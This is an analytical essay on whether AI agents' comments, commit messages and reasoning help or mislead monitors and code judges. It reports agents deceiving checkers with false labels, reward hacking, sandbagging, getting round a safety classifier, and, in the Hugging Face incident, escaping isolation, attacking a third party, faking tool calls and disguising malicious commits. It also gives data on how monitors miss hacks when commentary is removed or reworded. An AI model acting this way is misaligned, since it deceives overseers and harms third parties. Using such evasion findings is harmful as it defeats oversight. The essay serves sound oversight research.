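Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026, pages 141 to 143) describes a false line of code that may have had a deceptive purpose. During training, the model was told to complete a task without macros (small programs that run inside an application), Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of the script it set a variable, `No_macro_used=True`, which nothing in the script used.

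The agent broke the rule and left a statement that it hadn't. The variable had no effect on the program, so it could only matter to a person or program reading the code. Anthropic calls this an apparent attempt to fool automated checks.

Nothing the model wrote, in its chain of thought or elsewhere, mentioned grading. The evidence about its motive comes from an activation verbaliser, an earlier version of the same model that Anthropic trained to summarise in words what the activations at one token represent. Activations are the numbers inside the network as it processes that token.

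For the tokens in `No_macro_used=True`, the verbaliser produced descriptions such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "possibly to cheat detection". Others were about what the grader was likely to check. If these descriptions are accurate, the model was representing a grader when it wrote the line but never mentioned one.

Anthropic warns that the verbaliser can make up details. It treats a concept as well supported if it comes up consistently, especially across several tokens. The idea of a checker does, which supports the claim that the model was representing a checker. The story of a trick has less support, because the verbaliser is itself a language model and may have guessed the story from the same clues a human would use: a rule against macros, a script full of macros, and a label denying them.

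Anthropic also didn't test whether this hidden awareness of a grader affected what the model wrote. A test could work like the deletion test but inside the network, by suppressing the representation of a grader and seeing whether the false variable became less common. Anthropic used this kind of intervention elsewhere in the card. When the model was searching for login credentials, for example, strengthening a representation of unsafe code made it more likely to refuse. Without such a test, the `No_macro_used` evidence is good evidence that the model had a thought about checking, but only suggestive evidence of why it wrote the line.

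If the chain of thought doesn't mention an intention, that doesn't show whether the model had it. A model can act on something it doesn't write down, and Redwood Research's report of accidental training on Mythos Preview's reasoning is another reason not to assume a model is innocent because its reasoning mentions nothing wrong.

A stated motive can also mislead even if it is true. In another case in the card, an early version of the model got around a limit on its permissions by adding code to a configuration file, which it designed to disable itself after running. A comment said this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic accepts that as technically plausible, and removing the code would have that effect. But the verbaliser described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection", and internal features that Anthropic associates with manipulation were active at the time. The comment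 may therefore describe the code's effect accurately but leave out the main reason for it.

The internal evidence can conflict. When a safety classifier blocked the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script, the model left a gap for the setting and wrote a comment telling the user to add it at launch. Features linked to evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as a sign that the model was getting around a check, not that it thought this was wrong.

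### Innocent explanations of false text

Most false comments come with no internal evidence at all, and several ordinary causes can produce them.

Text that was true or hopeful when the agent wrote it can become stale if the work then changes or stops. For example, a pull request description written at the start becomes false if the agent never makes the changes. Events outside the code can also make text stale. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged over an hour before the agent created the fix. Comparing when the text and the code last changed will often reveal stale text.

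The agent may be mistaken. Bouzenia and Pradel found that RepairAgent and OpenHands misread the previous result in about 3% of the thoughts that followed a result. In another SWE-chat session, an agent added calls to set up a database and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. But its setup routine discarded every command because each began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user hit the same errors again. The reader can check what the agent had seen before it wrote the claim. If the tool results already contradicted the claim, a mistake is still possible but less likely.

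An agent can describe its work out of habit. Gong and colleagues found generic and placeholder descriptions, which may reflect a template more than any belief about the code. They advise users to avoid prompts based on templates. A line such as "All tests passed" could get into a script in the same way. If the same phrase appears in many runs, whatever their results, it's probably a habit.

Finally, an agent may report a limited success as a general one. An agent in SWE-chat tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real services, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it should start normally with the real ones, but it hung. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to the number of files checked and reported "All clean". Both agents had run a real check but claimed more than it showed. Overconfidence of this kind always makes the agent's work look better, so errors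 that all favour the agent aren't proof of deceit.

Neither stale text nor a misread result easily explains the `No_macro_used` variable, which was at the top of a script that did use macros. The model might have had a narrow idea of what counts as a macro, or a habit of adding labels that restate the instructions. Checking whether it adds the same kind of label when it obeys the rule would help distinguish habit from concealment.

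## How much does visible writing help a monitor to detect misconduct?

A monitor reads much of the same text as a human reviewer. A comment that openly describes a hack can help the monitor detect it, and a false label such as `No_macro_used=True` may make it less likely to flag one. Researchers can measure the effect by giving a monitor versions of the same runs that include more or less of the agent's text, and comparing how much misconduct it catches in each.

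Three studies have made such comparisons. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) gives the full results of OpenAI's 2025 comparison. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects thousands of hacks by agents that work in a command-line terminal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a set of labelled agent transcripts, in October 2025.

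| Study | Agents | Monitor | Fullest version of the run | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | An OpenAI reasoning model during its training | GPT-4o | Chain of thought, tool calls, final outputs | Tool calls and final outputs |
| Bercovich and colleagues | Three models from 2026, prompted to look for hacks | GPT-5.4 | Commentary, tool calls, tool results | Tool calls and tool results |
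| METR | 21 models on software and research tasks | Several, of which GPT-5 did best | Whole transcript, with reasoning where available | The transcript without the reasoning |

Every reduced version of the transcript keeps the tool calls, so it presumably also keeps the comments, scratch files and commit messages inside them. The studies therefore measure how much the agent's reasoning or commentary helps a monitor that can already read the agent's actions and the writing inside them.

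### Catching hacks with and without the agent's reasoning

Baker and colleagues tested their monitors on the two widespread hacks from OpenAI's training run. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made tests count as skipped. A text search could easily find both afterwards, so the researchers knew which runs contained them and could calculate each monitor's recall and precision.

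| What the monitor read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The chain of thought made a large difference, but the monitor that read it also flagged more runs that didn't contain the hack in question. These figures imply that, for every 1,000 hacks, the actions-only monitor caught 600 and flagged about 140 other runs, while the monitor that also read the chain of thought caught 950 and flagged about 280 others. Some of those other runs contained different hacks, which the monitors were also looking for, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Part of the improvement may come from a lower threshold for flagging any run, though that is unlikely to explain a rise from 40% to 93%.

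The actions-only monitor did much better on skipped tests than on early exits. The study doesn't explain why, but the difference may come from the code. A line that skips a test makes its effect explicit, and the agent can attach a message to it, as in the patch that skipped every test "due to unimplemented BuildTool". A line that ends a program is common in legitimate code, so it may be weaker evidence of misconduct. If this is right, a monitor depends most on the agent's prose when the code is ambiguous.

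A monitor can also do well without seeing any actions. In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a weaker agent that could edit the tests but was told not to. A GPT-4o monitor that read only this agent's chain of thought caught nearly all the cheating late in training, when the agent was cheating openly. That experiment had no penalty for suspicious thoughts. When the researchers added one, the agent eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it.

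### Setting the same rate of false alarms

Bercovich and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having the monitor score how suspicious each run was, from 0 to 1. Two standard measures summarize these scores. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detection at a 5% false positive rate is the share of hacks the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of honest runs. The second measure is closer to how people use monitors, because somebody has to read the flagged runs. METR estimates that its own staff could handle a false positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation.

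The study used 3,632 hacks and 2,352 honest runs by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The researchers made two edited versions of every hack. One reworded the commentary to remove explicit mentions of hacking but kept the technical steps, and the other removed the commentary.

| Agent's commentary | AUC | Hacks caught, flagging 5% of honest runs | Average score of a hack |
|---|---|---|---|
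| Intact | 0.97 | 82% | 0.96 |
| Reworded | 0.95 | 62% | 0.91 |
| Removed | 0.92 | 44% | 0.82 |

Removing the commentary barely lowers the AUC but nearly halves detection, so the AUC alone understates how much the monitor loses. On the full set, a monitor that flags about 118 honest runs would catch roughly 2,990 hacks with the commentary and 1,600 without it. The two measures differ because the threshold for flagging a run is high. The average scores imply that it was above 0.75, so a hack that still looked quite suspicious could score just below it and be missed.

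About half of the loss in detection came from rewording the commentary to take out admissions, and half from removing the commentary that remained. The remaining commentary therefore still helped the monitor, perhaps because a description of the technical steps makes a long series of commands easier to follow. Rewording reduced detection most for the types of hack that most resemble legitimate work, which fits the idea that prose matters most when the actions are ambiguous.

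Of the three studies, this one probably comes closest to testing visible writing. Bercovich and colleagues call the text they removed "reasoning", "chain-of-thought" and "commentary". Outside developers rarely get raw chains of thought, so the agents probably wrote much of this text openly between commands. The paper doesn't mention code comments, but the version without commentary keeps the tool calls, so comments in commands and files presumably survived. If so, the 44% includes any help those comments gave the monitor.

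The exact percentages are hard to apply elsewhere, partly because the researchers apparently edited only the hacks. The honest runs have the same average score, 0.18, in all three comparisons. A monitor that never sees commentary would read honest runs without it too. If honest runs look more suspicious without commentary, the threshold would have to rise and the monitor would catch fewer than 44% of hacks. If they look less suspicious, it would catch more.

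Second, the agents were prompted to look for ways to pass the checks without doing the task as intended. Such an agent has little reason to hide what it is doing, and the researchers labelled only 38 of the hacks as attempts to present an exploit as legitimate behaviour. Agents that cheat without being asked may write less candidly, which would make their commentary less useful to a monitor.

The loss also varied by model. Without commentary, the monitor's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.88 on Gemini's hacks, but only from 0.98 to 0.95 on GPT-5.4's. The researchers suggest that some models' actions are easier to interpret than others'. But GPT-5.4 was also the monitor, and it may be better at recognising hacks like its own.

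### When the work gives the misconduct away

By contrast, METR found that hiding the reasoning from its monitors made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking. It did make them worse at detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability.

METR's explanation is that a reward hack has to appear somewhere in the agent's output, usually in its code, while sandbagging may leave no trace there. In one MALT transcript, for example, an agent wrote that it had tried many methods, couldn't reach the required 90% accuracy and so couldn't continue. It had used about half of its tokens, on a task that other models and people had completed. The message might be an honest report by an agent that gave up early, or a cover story. A reader can't tell which from the visible text, but could from a chain of thought containing "I want to sabotage this task".

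The explanation makes sense, but the design of the experiment also favoured this result. METR had no natural examples of serious sandbagging, so it prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and told it not to get caught in its code or outputs. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it had been told to do this, so METR had another model edit those lines to make the sandbagging look like the agent's own choice. The reasoning therefore often stated the intention to sandbag, while the agent had been told to keep its outputs clean. METR's summary calls access to reasoning "key", but the report later describes the effect of losing it as a "slight dip".

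The result for reward hacking is weaker than it looks, because few of the hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide. MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking in total, and for one monitor, o4-mini, the estimated AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89. With a range that wide, a drop of 0.05, as in *Terminal Wrench*, could easily go undetected. METR also found some of its examples by searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", which probably favours agents that wrote about what they were doing.

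The studies also used different monitors. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, while METR's best monitor was GPT-5, which may be better at recognising a hack from the code alone. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 is newer still and missed many more of the *Terminal Wrench* hacks when it couldn't see the commentary. The most likely explanation is that how much reasoning helps a monitor detect reward hacking depends on how obvious the hack is in the code, and that METR had too few examples to measure the benefit.

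METR also rewrote the reasoning in four ways: as a summary, in vague language, in a mixture of languages, and with irrelevant details added. None of these changed the monitors' performance much. For the vague version, METR told the editing model to keep any mention of how the agent intended to perform. In *Terminal Wrench*, the rewording removed such admissions, and detection fell by 20 percentage points. Monitors seem to work on unusual prose as long as the agent still states its intentions.

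Even a plain statement of intent doesn't help if the monitor overlooks it. One MALT agent had to make a program run faster. It changed the clock that the scorer would use, and added a comment describing this as a trick to "shrink the notion of time seen by the scorer". Despite this comment, the monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without interfering with timers. METR thinks that better prompts and stronger models would fix many failures like this. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that companies' real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

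### Inferring motives in the Hugging Face attack

In these studies, the monitor only had to decide whether misconduct had occurred. After an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, investigators knew what the agents had done and wanted to know why.

OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

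Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included raw chains of thought. To study motives, they had AI analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label each one's apparent reasons, with more than one allowed:

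| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts of 97 and 89 are close and most agents had both reasons, so these counts barely separate the two main explanations. The difference is clearer where the analysis agents judged each agent's primary motive. They chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

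The agents' situation is better evidence for the conclusion. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking in. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible by the intended route. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained any other way, so information about the scorer was more useful to them than another copy of the flag. In fact, OpenAI's set-up had no such check.

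The tasks that the agents discussed also provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's stated reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. This suggests that the agents wanted to pass tasks they were stuck on, but it fits both explanations of the attack, since an agent stuck on a hard task could want either the solution or a way to fool the scorer.

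Investigators probably could not have inferred the motive with much confidence from the messages alone. The messages were short, full of abbreviations and hard to understand without context. For example, Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They relied heavily on tracing messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

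The agents' candor seems to have depended on who might read their writing. They discussed cheating openly in messages to each other but used bland descriptions in text that Hugging Face might read, so a monitor that read only the commit messages would have found nothing wrong. One agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository with the commit message "isolated diagnostics", and another described a malicious file as a "standalone metadata test".

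The analysis agents had trouble with the first of these cases even though they had the full transcript. One wrote it up without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that this write-up had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues found that their analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the analysis model had misled them.

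The record of actions was also unreliable in places, because agents had developed a way to fake tool calls. About 7% of the transcripts showed a command that hadn't run or an output that the command hadn't produced. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler ones. The agents showed no similar interest in altering their chains of thought, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them. In this case, the chains of thought were therefore probably a better guide to motive than the commit messages or parts of the action record.

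### Separating comments, notes and commit messages

None of these comparisons shows how much a code comment, a scratch file or a commit message helps a monitor on its own. The three studies varied the chain of thought or the general commentary, but not the writing inside the actions.

An experimenter could start with a large set of hacked and honest runs, hide the chain of thought throughout, and then remove one kind of visible writing at a time. For each kind *k*, the result would be

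Δ(*k*) = *D*(all) − *D*(all except *k*)

where *D* is the share of hacked runs that the monitor catches when it flags 5% of honest runs. The honest runs would need the same edits as the hacked ones, with the threshold set again for each version. A positive Δ would mean that the text helps the monitor, and a negative one that it misleads the monitor.

In the date-parser run, the comment "Hard-coded to get test_leap_day passing" should raise the monitor's suspicion, while the commit message "Fix leap-year parsing" might lower it. Removing both at once could show no effect, even if each had a strong one, because the two could cancel out. The comment and the note in `TODO.md` both show that the parser still needs work, so removing only one of them might also change little. The experimenter should therefore also test versions that keep only one kind of writing. With five kinds (comments, scratch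 files, commit messages, printed messages and messages to the user), that makes twelve versions of each run: one with everything, one with nothing, five with one kind missing and five with only one kind left.

Removing comments from a transcript would require deleting every copy, because they appear again in the tool result when an agent reopens the file. A tool that deletes only comments would miss variable names such as `No_macro_used`, which also carry meaning.

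The *Terminal Wrench* data are public and probably large enough to measure the effect of a single kind of text. With 3,632 hacks, the sampling error on a detection rate of 44% is under two percentage points either way, although it would be larger after allowing for the many runs that share a task. But those agents had been told to hack, so their comments may be unusually frank. MALT's 103 natural hacks are more realistic, but the sampling error on a detection rate of 87% is more than six points either way, which could hide the effect. A convincing answer would need a much larger collection of unprompted hacks.

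## Do judges of code believe the comments and the agent's own account?

A monitor looks for misconduct, but a judge usually has to decide whether the work is right, and an agent often gives its own answer to that question in its visible writing. In the date-parser run, the agent states in its final report that leap-year dates now parse correctly, which is what a judge would need to find out. A judge can test that claim if it can run the code; otherwise it has to weigh the claim against the code it reads.

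### False comments in finished programs

The simplest case is a finished program, where comments are the main visible writing. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026, first released in 2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by people. They removed the original comments and asked language models whether each program did what the problem required, then asked again after making one of six changes that didn't affect what the program did.

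Four of the changes were added comments. One called the code correct, one attributed it to an expert, one attributed it to a beginner, and one misdescribed what it did. Of the other two changes, one replaced the variable names with random letters and one added an unused function. The table shows how the comments affected two judges on the Python programs. A judge's false positive rate is the share of incorrect programs that it passes.

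| Comment added (example) | GPT-4o passes, correct programs | GPT-4o passes, incorrect programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| `# correct code` | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| `# This code is written by an expert developer` | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| `# A beginner wrote this snippet` | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
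| `# Make an empty tuple` (a false description) | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |

The words "correct code" raised GPT-4o's false positive rate on Python by 12 percentage points, so it passed about 98 of the 200 incorrect programs instead of 74. The claim of expertise had a much smaller effect, changing GPT-4o's pass rate by at most 4.3 points in each of C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. It made Claude slightly stricter in all of these languages except Java.

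The study's headline figure, a fall of up to 26.7 points in GPT-4o's accuracy, comes from false descriptions on correct Java programs, not from either of these comments. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.8% because GPT-4o rejected correct code when the comments described something else. A human reviewer might also object to a comment that misdescribes the code, but Moon and colleagues had asked only whether the program did the task.

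The "correct code" comment mostly made the judges more lenient, without making them much worse at telling good code from bad. GPT-4o's accuracy on Python, averaged over correct and incorrect programs, fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%. Claude's rose from 72.5% to 74.1%, because it had been rejecting too many correct programs and the comment made it less strict. If every program carried the same comment, their ranking might change little.

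The comment does more harm when only some programs have it. LLaMA-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, passed 48.0% of incorrect JavaScript programs labelled "correct code", almost the same as the 48.5% of correct programs it passed without a comment.

Candor can also lower a score. With the beginner comment, Claude judged 48.4% of correct JavaScript programs to be correct, down from 67.2%. An agent that admits doubt about correct work could lose marks in the same way. If the judge's score is also a training reward, the agent has a reason to stop admitting doubt.

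False descriptions affected the larger GPT-4o and LLaMA models more than the smaller ones. They changed accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 19.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 11.7 for the 8-billion-parameter one. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a comment contradicts the task, but then draw the wrong conclusion about the code.

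Comments may have this effect partly because reading them is easier than tracing the code. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 models could reason about programs, some of which contained comments and print statements that contradicted the code. The models often relied on this text instead of following the code's logic. Performance fell by 23.2% on average, and still fell by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step.

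Moon and colleagues tried to make a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rely more on the code by having it write test cases, but not run them, before giving its verdict. False descriptions then lowered its accuracy on correct Python programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. The tests helped less against the comment "correct code", which still raised the false positive rate by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 before. Accuracy on programs without added comments fell from 71.6% to about 67%.

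### The value of ordinary comments

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that judges did slightly better with comments left in the code. This is a reason to keep them, though the results above might suggest removing them before a judge sees the code.

Their benchmark gives a judge two answers to the same problem, one that passes every test and one that fails at least one test. The judge picks the answer it thinks is correct, so guessing would score 50%. Language models wrote the answers, including the comments, while trying to solve the problem. For the code generation task, the researchers compared three versions of each answer: the code without comments, the code with comments, and the full response with any explanation around the code.

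| Judge | Code without comments | Code with comments | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 judges | 69.3% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| RM-R1-32B, trained to judge | 62.5% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.3% | 78.0% | 79.0% |

Ten of the 12 judges did better with comments than without, and 11 did better with the full response than with only the code and comments. But the average gain from each addition was only about one point, while swapping the order of the two answers could change a judge's accuracy by as much as 14 points.

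The two best judges gained little or nothing from the extra text, while RM-R1-32B gained almost five points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with the full response, and Claude 4 Sonnet did best without comments. With around 1,000 pairs of answers, a one-point difference for a single judge could easily be chance. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a judge that can follow the code needs less help from an explanation.

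In the 2026 version of the benchmark, Jiang and colleagues also planted misleading comments. All of the judges were unstable under this and other changes, such as renamed variables.

### When a comment counts as evidence

These findings are compatible, because a comment is evidence of correctness only to the extent that correct code is more likely to carry it. This can be written as a likelihood ratio:

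*L* = P(comment | correct) / P(comment | incorrect)

A judge should multiply the odds of correctness it estimates from the code alone by *L*, the number of times more often the comment appears in correct code than in incorrect code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers write "handles leap years" in 60% of correct date parsers and 20% of incorrect ones. Then *L* is 3, and a judge that gave a parser a 50% chance of being correct from the code alone should raise that to 75% after reading the comment.

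Now suppose that an experimenter adds the comment to every parser. The comment is now equally common on correct and incorrect parsers, so *L* is 1, the comment carries no information, and the judge should stay at 50%. If the judge still goes to 75%, as it did before, it will pass more correct parsers and more incorrect ones. The phrase "correct code" had this effect on the judges in Moon and colleagues' study.

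*Bias in the Loop* (2026) found the same pattern when judges chose between two pieces of code. In one version, a confident but subtly flawed justification accompanied one option. In another, the two pieces of code were identical, but one came with a long note defending it. Several of the cues tested moved judges towards the favoured option, which improved accuracy when that option was right and reduced it when it was wrong. The three judges included small models such as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about the strongest judges.

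Real agents fall between these cases. Their claims carry some information, but the agents make more mistakes in their own favour than against themselves, as in the *AgentSWE* reports. A judge should therefore become only slightly more confident that the code is correct when an agent reports success, but much more confident that it is incorrect when the agent admits failure. In `dates.py`, the comment "other leap years still fail" should count for more than the commit message "Fix leap-year parsing".

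### Judging a whole run

In a whole run, the agent has many more chances to describe its work. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to read a whole run and predict whether it succeeded. They call the judge an execution-free verifier because it reads the record without running the code. They built it by fine-tuning the 14B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, on 5,700 runs, half of them successful. The verifier answers YES or NO, and its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

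A 32B agent tried each problem in SWE-bench Verified 26 times, and the verifier picked the run with the highest score. Best@26 is the percentage of problems for which the picked run contains a correct patch. A single attempt succeeded about 34% of the time, so picking at random would give roughly the same Best@26. A perfect verifier would reach 64.4%, because none of the 26 attempts worked on the remaining problems.

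Jain and colleagues trained separate verifiers on reduced versions of the run to find out which parts mattered. The "thoughts" are the text the agent writes before each action. The last column converts Best@26 into a number of problems out of the benchmark's 500.

| What the verifier reads | Runs classified correctly | Best@26 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch and whole run | 71.8% | 42.8% | 214 |
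| Run without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% | 207 |
| Final patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% | 188 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the agent's thoughts play a considerable role. The accuracy figures support this: adding the whole run to the patch raises accuracy by 3.8 points, and removing the thoughts eliminates 3.1 of those points. But the Best@26 figures are evidence against it. Removing the thoughts reduces the number of problems solved by only seven, which could be chance, while also removing the commands and their results reduces it by another 19.

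The measures may differ because they compare different sets of runs. Accuracy covers runs on easy and hard problems together, and an agent struggling with a hard problem often says so. Best@26 compares 26 attempts at the same problem, which may all end with similar claims of success. To tell those attempts apart, the verifier may need to see what the agent ran and the output it got. Jain and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

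Like the monitor studies, the comparison doesn't isolate visible writing, because a run without thoughts still includes the writing inside the tool calls. Each verifier also learned from its own version of the runs, so one trained without thoughts could learn to rely on other text instead. The experiment therefore measures how much the thoughts add to everything else, which may be less than how much the full verifier relies on them.

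On average, the agent's account helped the verifier, or at least didn't hurt it, but it can still mislead the verifier in a particular run. Jain and colleagues describe a failed attempt to fix a bug in SymPy, a Python mathematics library. The agent replaced one way of inverting a permutation with another and declared, "Great! The fix works." Before submitting, it said it had reproduced the issue, implemented and verified a fix, handled edge cases and kept the code compatible with earlier versions. The patch was wrong, but the verifier answered YES.

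The researchers then looked at the verifier's attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. They divided the run into overlapping stretches and averaged the attention each received as the verifier produced its YES. The list of achievements and the passage about the fix working had the highest averages.

A wider set of four stretches also included the output of the agent's test script, "SUCCESS: Homomorphism created successfully". Agents in this set-up write that script, `reproduce_issue.py`, themselves, although its output looks like evidence from the environment. The script may have run a real check before printing the message, but the agent chose both the check and the word "SUCCESS", much as the date-parser agent chose to print "All tests passed".

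Attention weights aren't proof that these claims caused the mistake. A model may give a token a high weight even if that token has little effect on the answer. Models also combine information as they process text, so the numbers stored at the word "works" may already reflect the patch that came before it. This is also only one failed run, and if the verifier attends just as much to closing summaries when it is right, attention on the summary doesn't explain why it was wrong here.

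A deletion test would be stronger evidence. An experimenter could remove the list of achievements, or replace it with "I have not confirmed that this works", and score the same run again. If the verdict changed to NO, the claims would have been responsible for the original verdict.

### Adding tests that run

Jain and colleagues addressed this by combining the verifier with executed tests. They trained another agent to write ten tests for each problem and ran every candidate patch against them. They also ran the project's existing tests to catch patches that broke something else.

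Tests alone scored 43.7%, hardly better than the verifier's 42.8%. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best incorrect one. Occasionally, a test gave an incorrect patch a better result than a correct one.

The combined method keeps only the runs that the verifier ranks highest. Among these, each run's score is

*score* = *tests passed* + P(YES)

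where P(YES) is the verifier's score, and a patch gets no credit for the new tests if another candidate does better on the existing ones. The verifier's score is never more than 1, so it mainly breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests.

This raised Best@26 to 51.0%, or 255 of the 500 problems. The combination achieved more than half of the possible improvement from random choice to perfect choice, compared with a little over a quarter for the verifier alone. With only the existing tests, the combination reached 47.4%, so the new tests also helped.

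Combining the verifier with tests works because they tend to make different mistakes. A confident summary may mislead the verifier, but it can't make a patch pass a test. The protection is incomplete because the verifier still determines which runs are kept, so a correct patch with an unimpressive account could be dropped before its test results count. A faulty patch with a persuasive account can also still be selected if the tests are too weak to catch the fault.

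### A company test that found no effect

In *The effort halo*, Faros AI, which sells software for analysing engineering work, reports that comments had almost no effect on its own judge. The company took patches that had failed their tests, changed only the comments and scored them again. This was a direct test of the effect of comments, but the company was testing its own product, and it gives less detail than the academic studies.

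The judge works from a checklist. For each task, one model explores the project and lists what a correct solution should do, with a weight for each item. A second model then scores the patch from 0 to 1 against this list, without running the code. Adding neutral comments, or comments that repeated the wording of the task, changed the average score by −0.009. Adding professional, persuasive comments that claimed the patch was correct and complete changed it by +0.003, and removing the original comments changed it by −0.006. Faros couldn't distinguish any of these changes from zero.

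The company had expected comments to matter because the models whose failed patches scored too highly also wrote more comments (a correlation of 0.50). The experiment suggests that something else about those models' code explains the high scores. Anyone who looks only at correlations could easily conclude that the comments caused them.

Several differences in design could explain why Faros found no effect and Moon and colleagues found a large one.

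| | Moon and colleagues | Faros AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whole competition programs, correct and incorrect | Patches to existing projects, all failed |
| Judge's task | Decide whether the program is correct | Score the patch against a checklist |
| Claim of correctness | "correct code" at the top | Persuasive comments in the patch |
| False description of the code | Tested | Not tested |
| Judges | Named models from 2025 or earlier | Two unnamed models |

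The checklist is probably the most important difference. A comment claiming that the whole patch is correct doesn't show that the patch meets any particular requirement, so it is less useful to a judge working through a checklist. The two studies' results for padding support this. When Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions to incorrect Python programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 53% of them instead of 37%. When Faros added logging, error handling and comments to 149 failed Python patches, the average score fell by 0.05, with the largest drop on checklist items about staying within the scope of the task. A judge without such items may treat the same additions as a sign of thoroughness.

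The type of code may matter too. A comment at the top of a program a few hundred characters long is more prominent than one in a patch to a large project. Faros also didn't test false descriptions, which had the largest effect on GPT-4o. If persuasive comments raise the scores of some patches and lower those of others, an average can hide both changes.

Faros has a commercial interest in showing that its judge is hard to manipulate, and it doesn't say how many patches it used in the comment experiments. But it also published the unflattering result that its judge scored failed code far too highly. On one set of tasks, one model's patches that passed none of their tests still scored 0.86 on average. Faros thinks the overall structure of the code raised the scores, though it reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations. If that is right, removing the comments wouldn't stop this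 judge from overrating failed code.

### Stronger and newer judges

Newer judges may be harder to mislead, but the evidence is indirect. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weaker judges of factual answers accepted more wrong answers when they could also read the reasoning behind them. Stronger judges were more selective and sometimes used the reasoning to judge more accurately. This fits the *CodeJudgeBench* results, where the best judges depended least on comments, but it conflicts with Moon and colleagues' finding that larger models were more vulnerable to false descriptions. A judge's ability to follow the code may matter more than its size.

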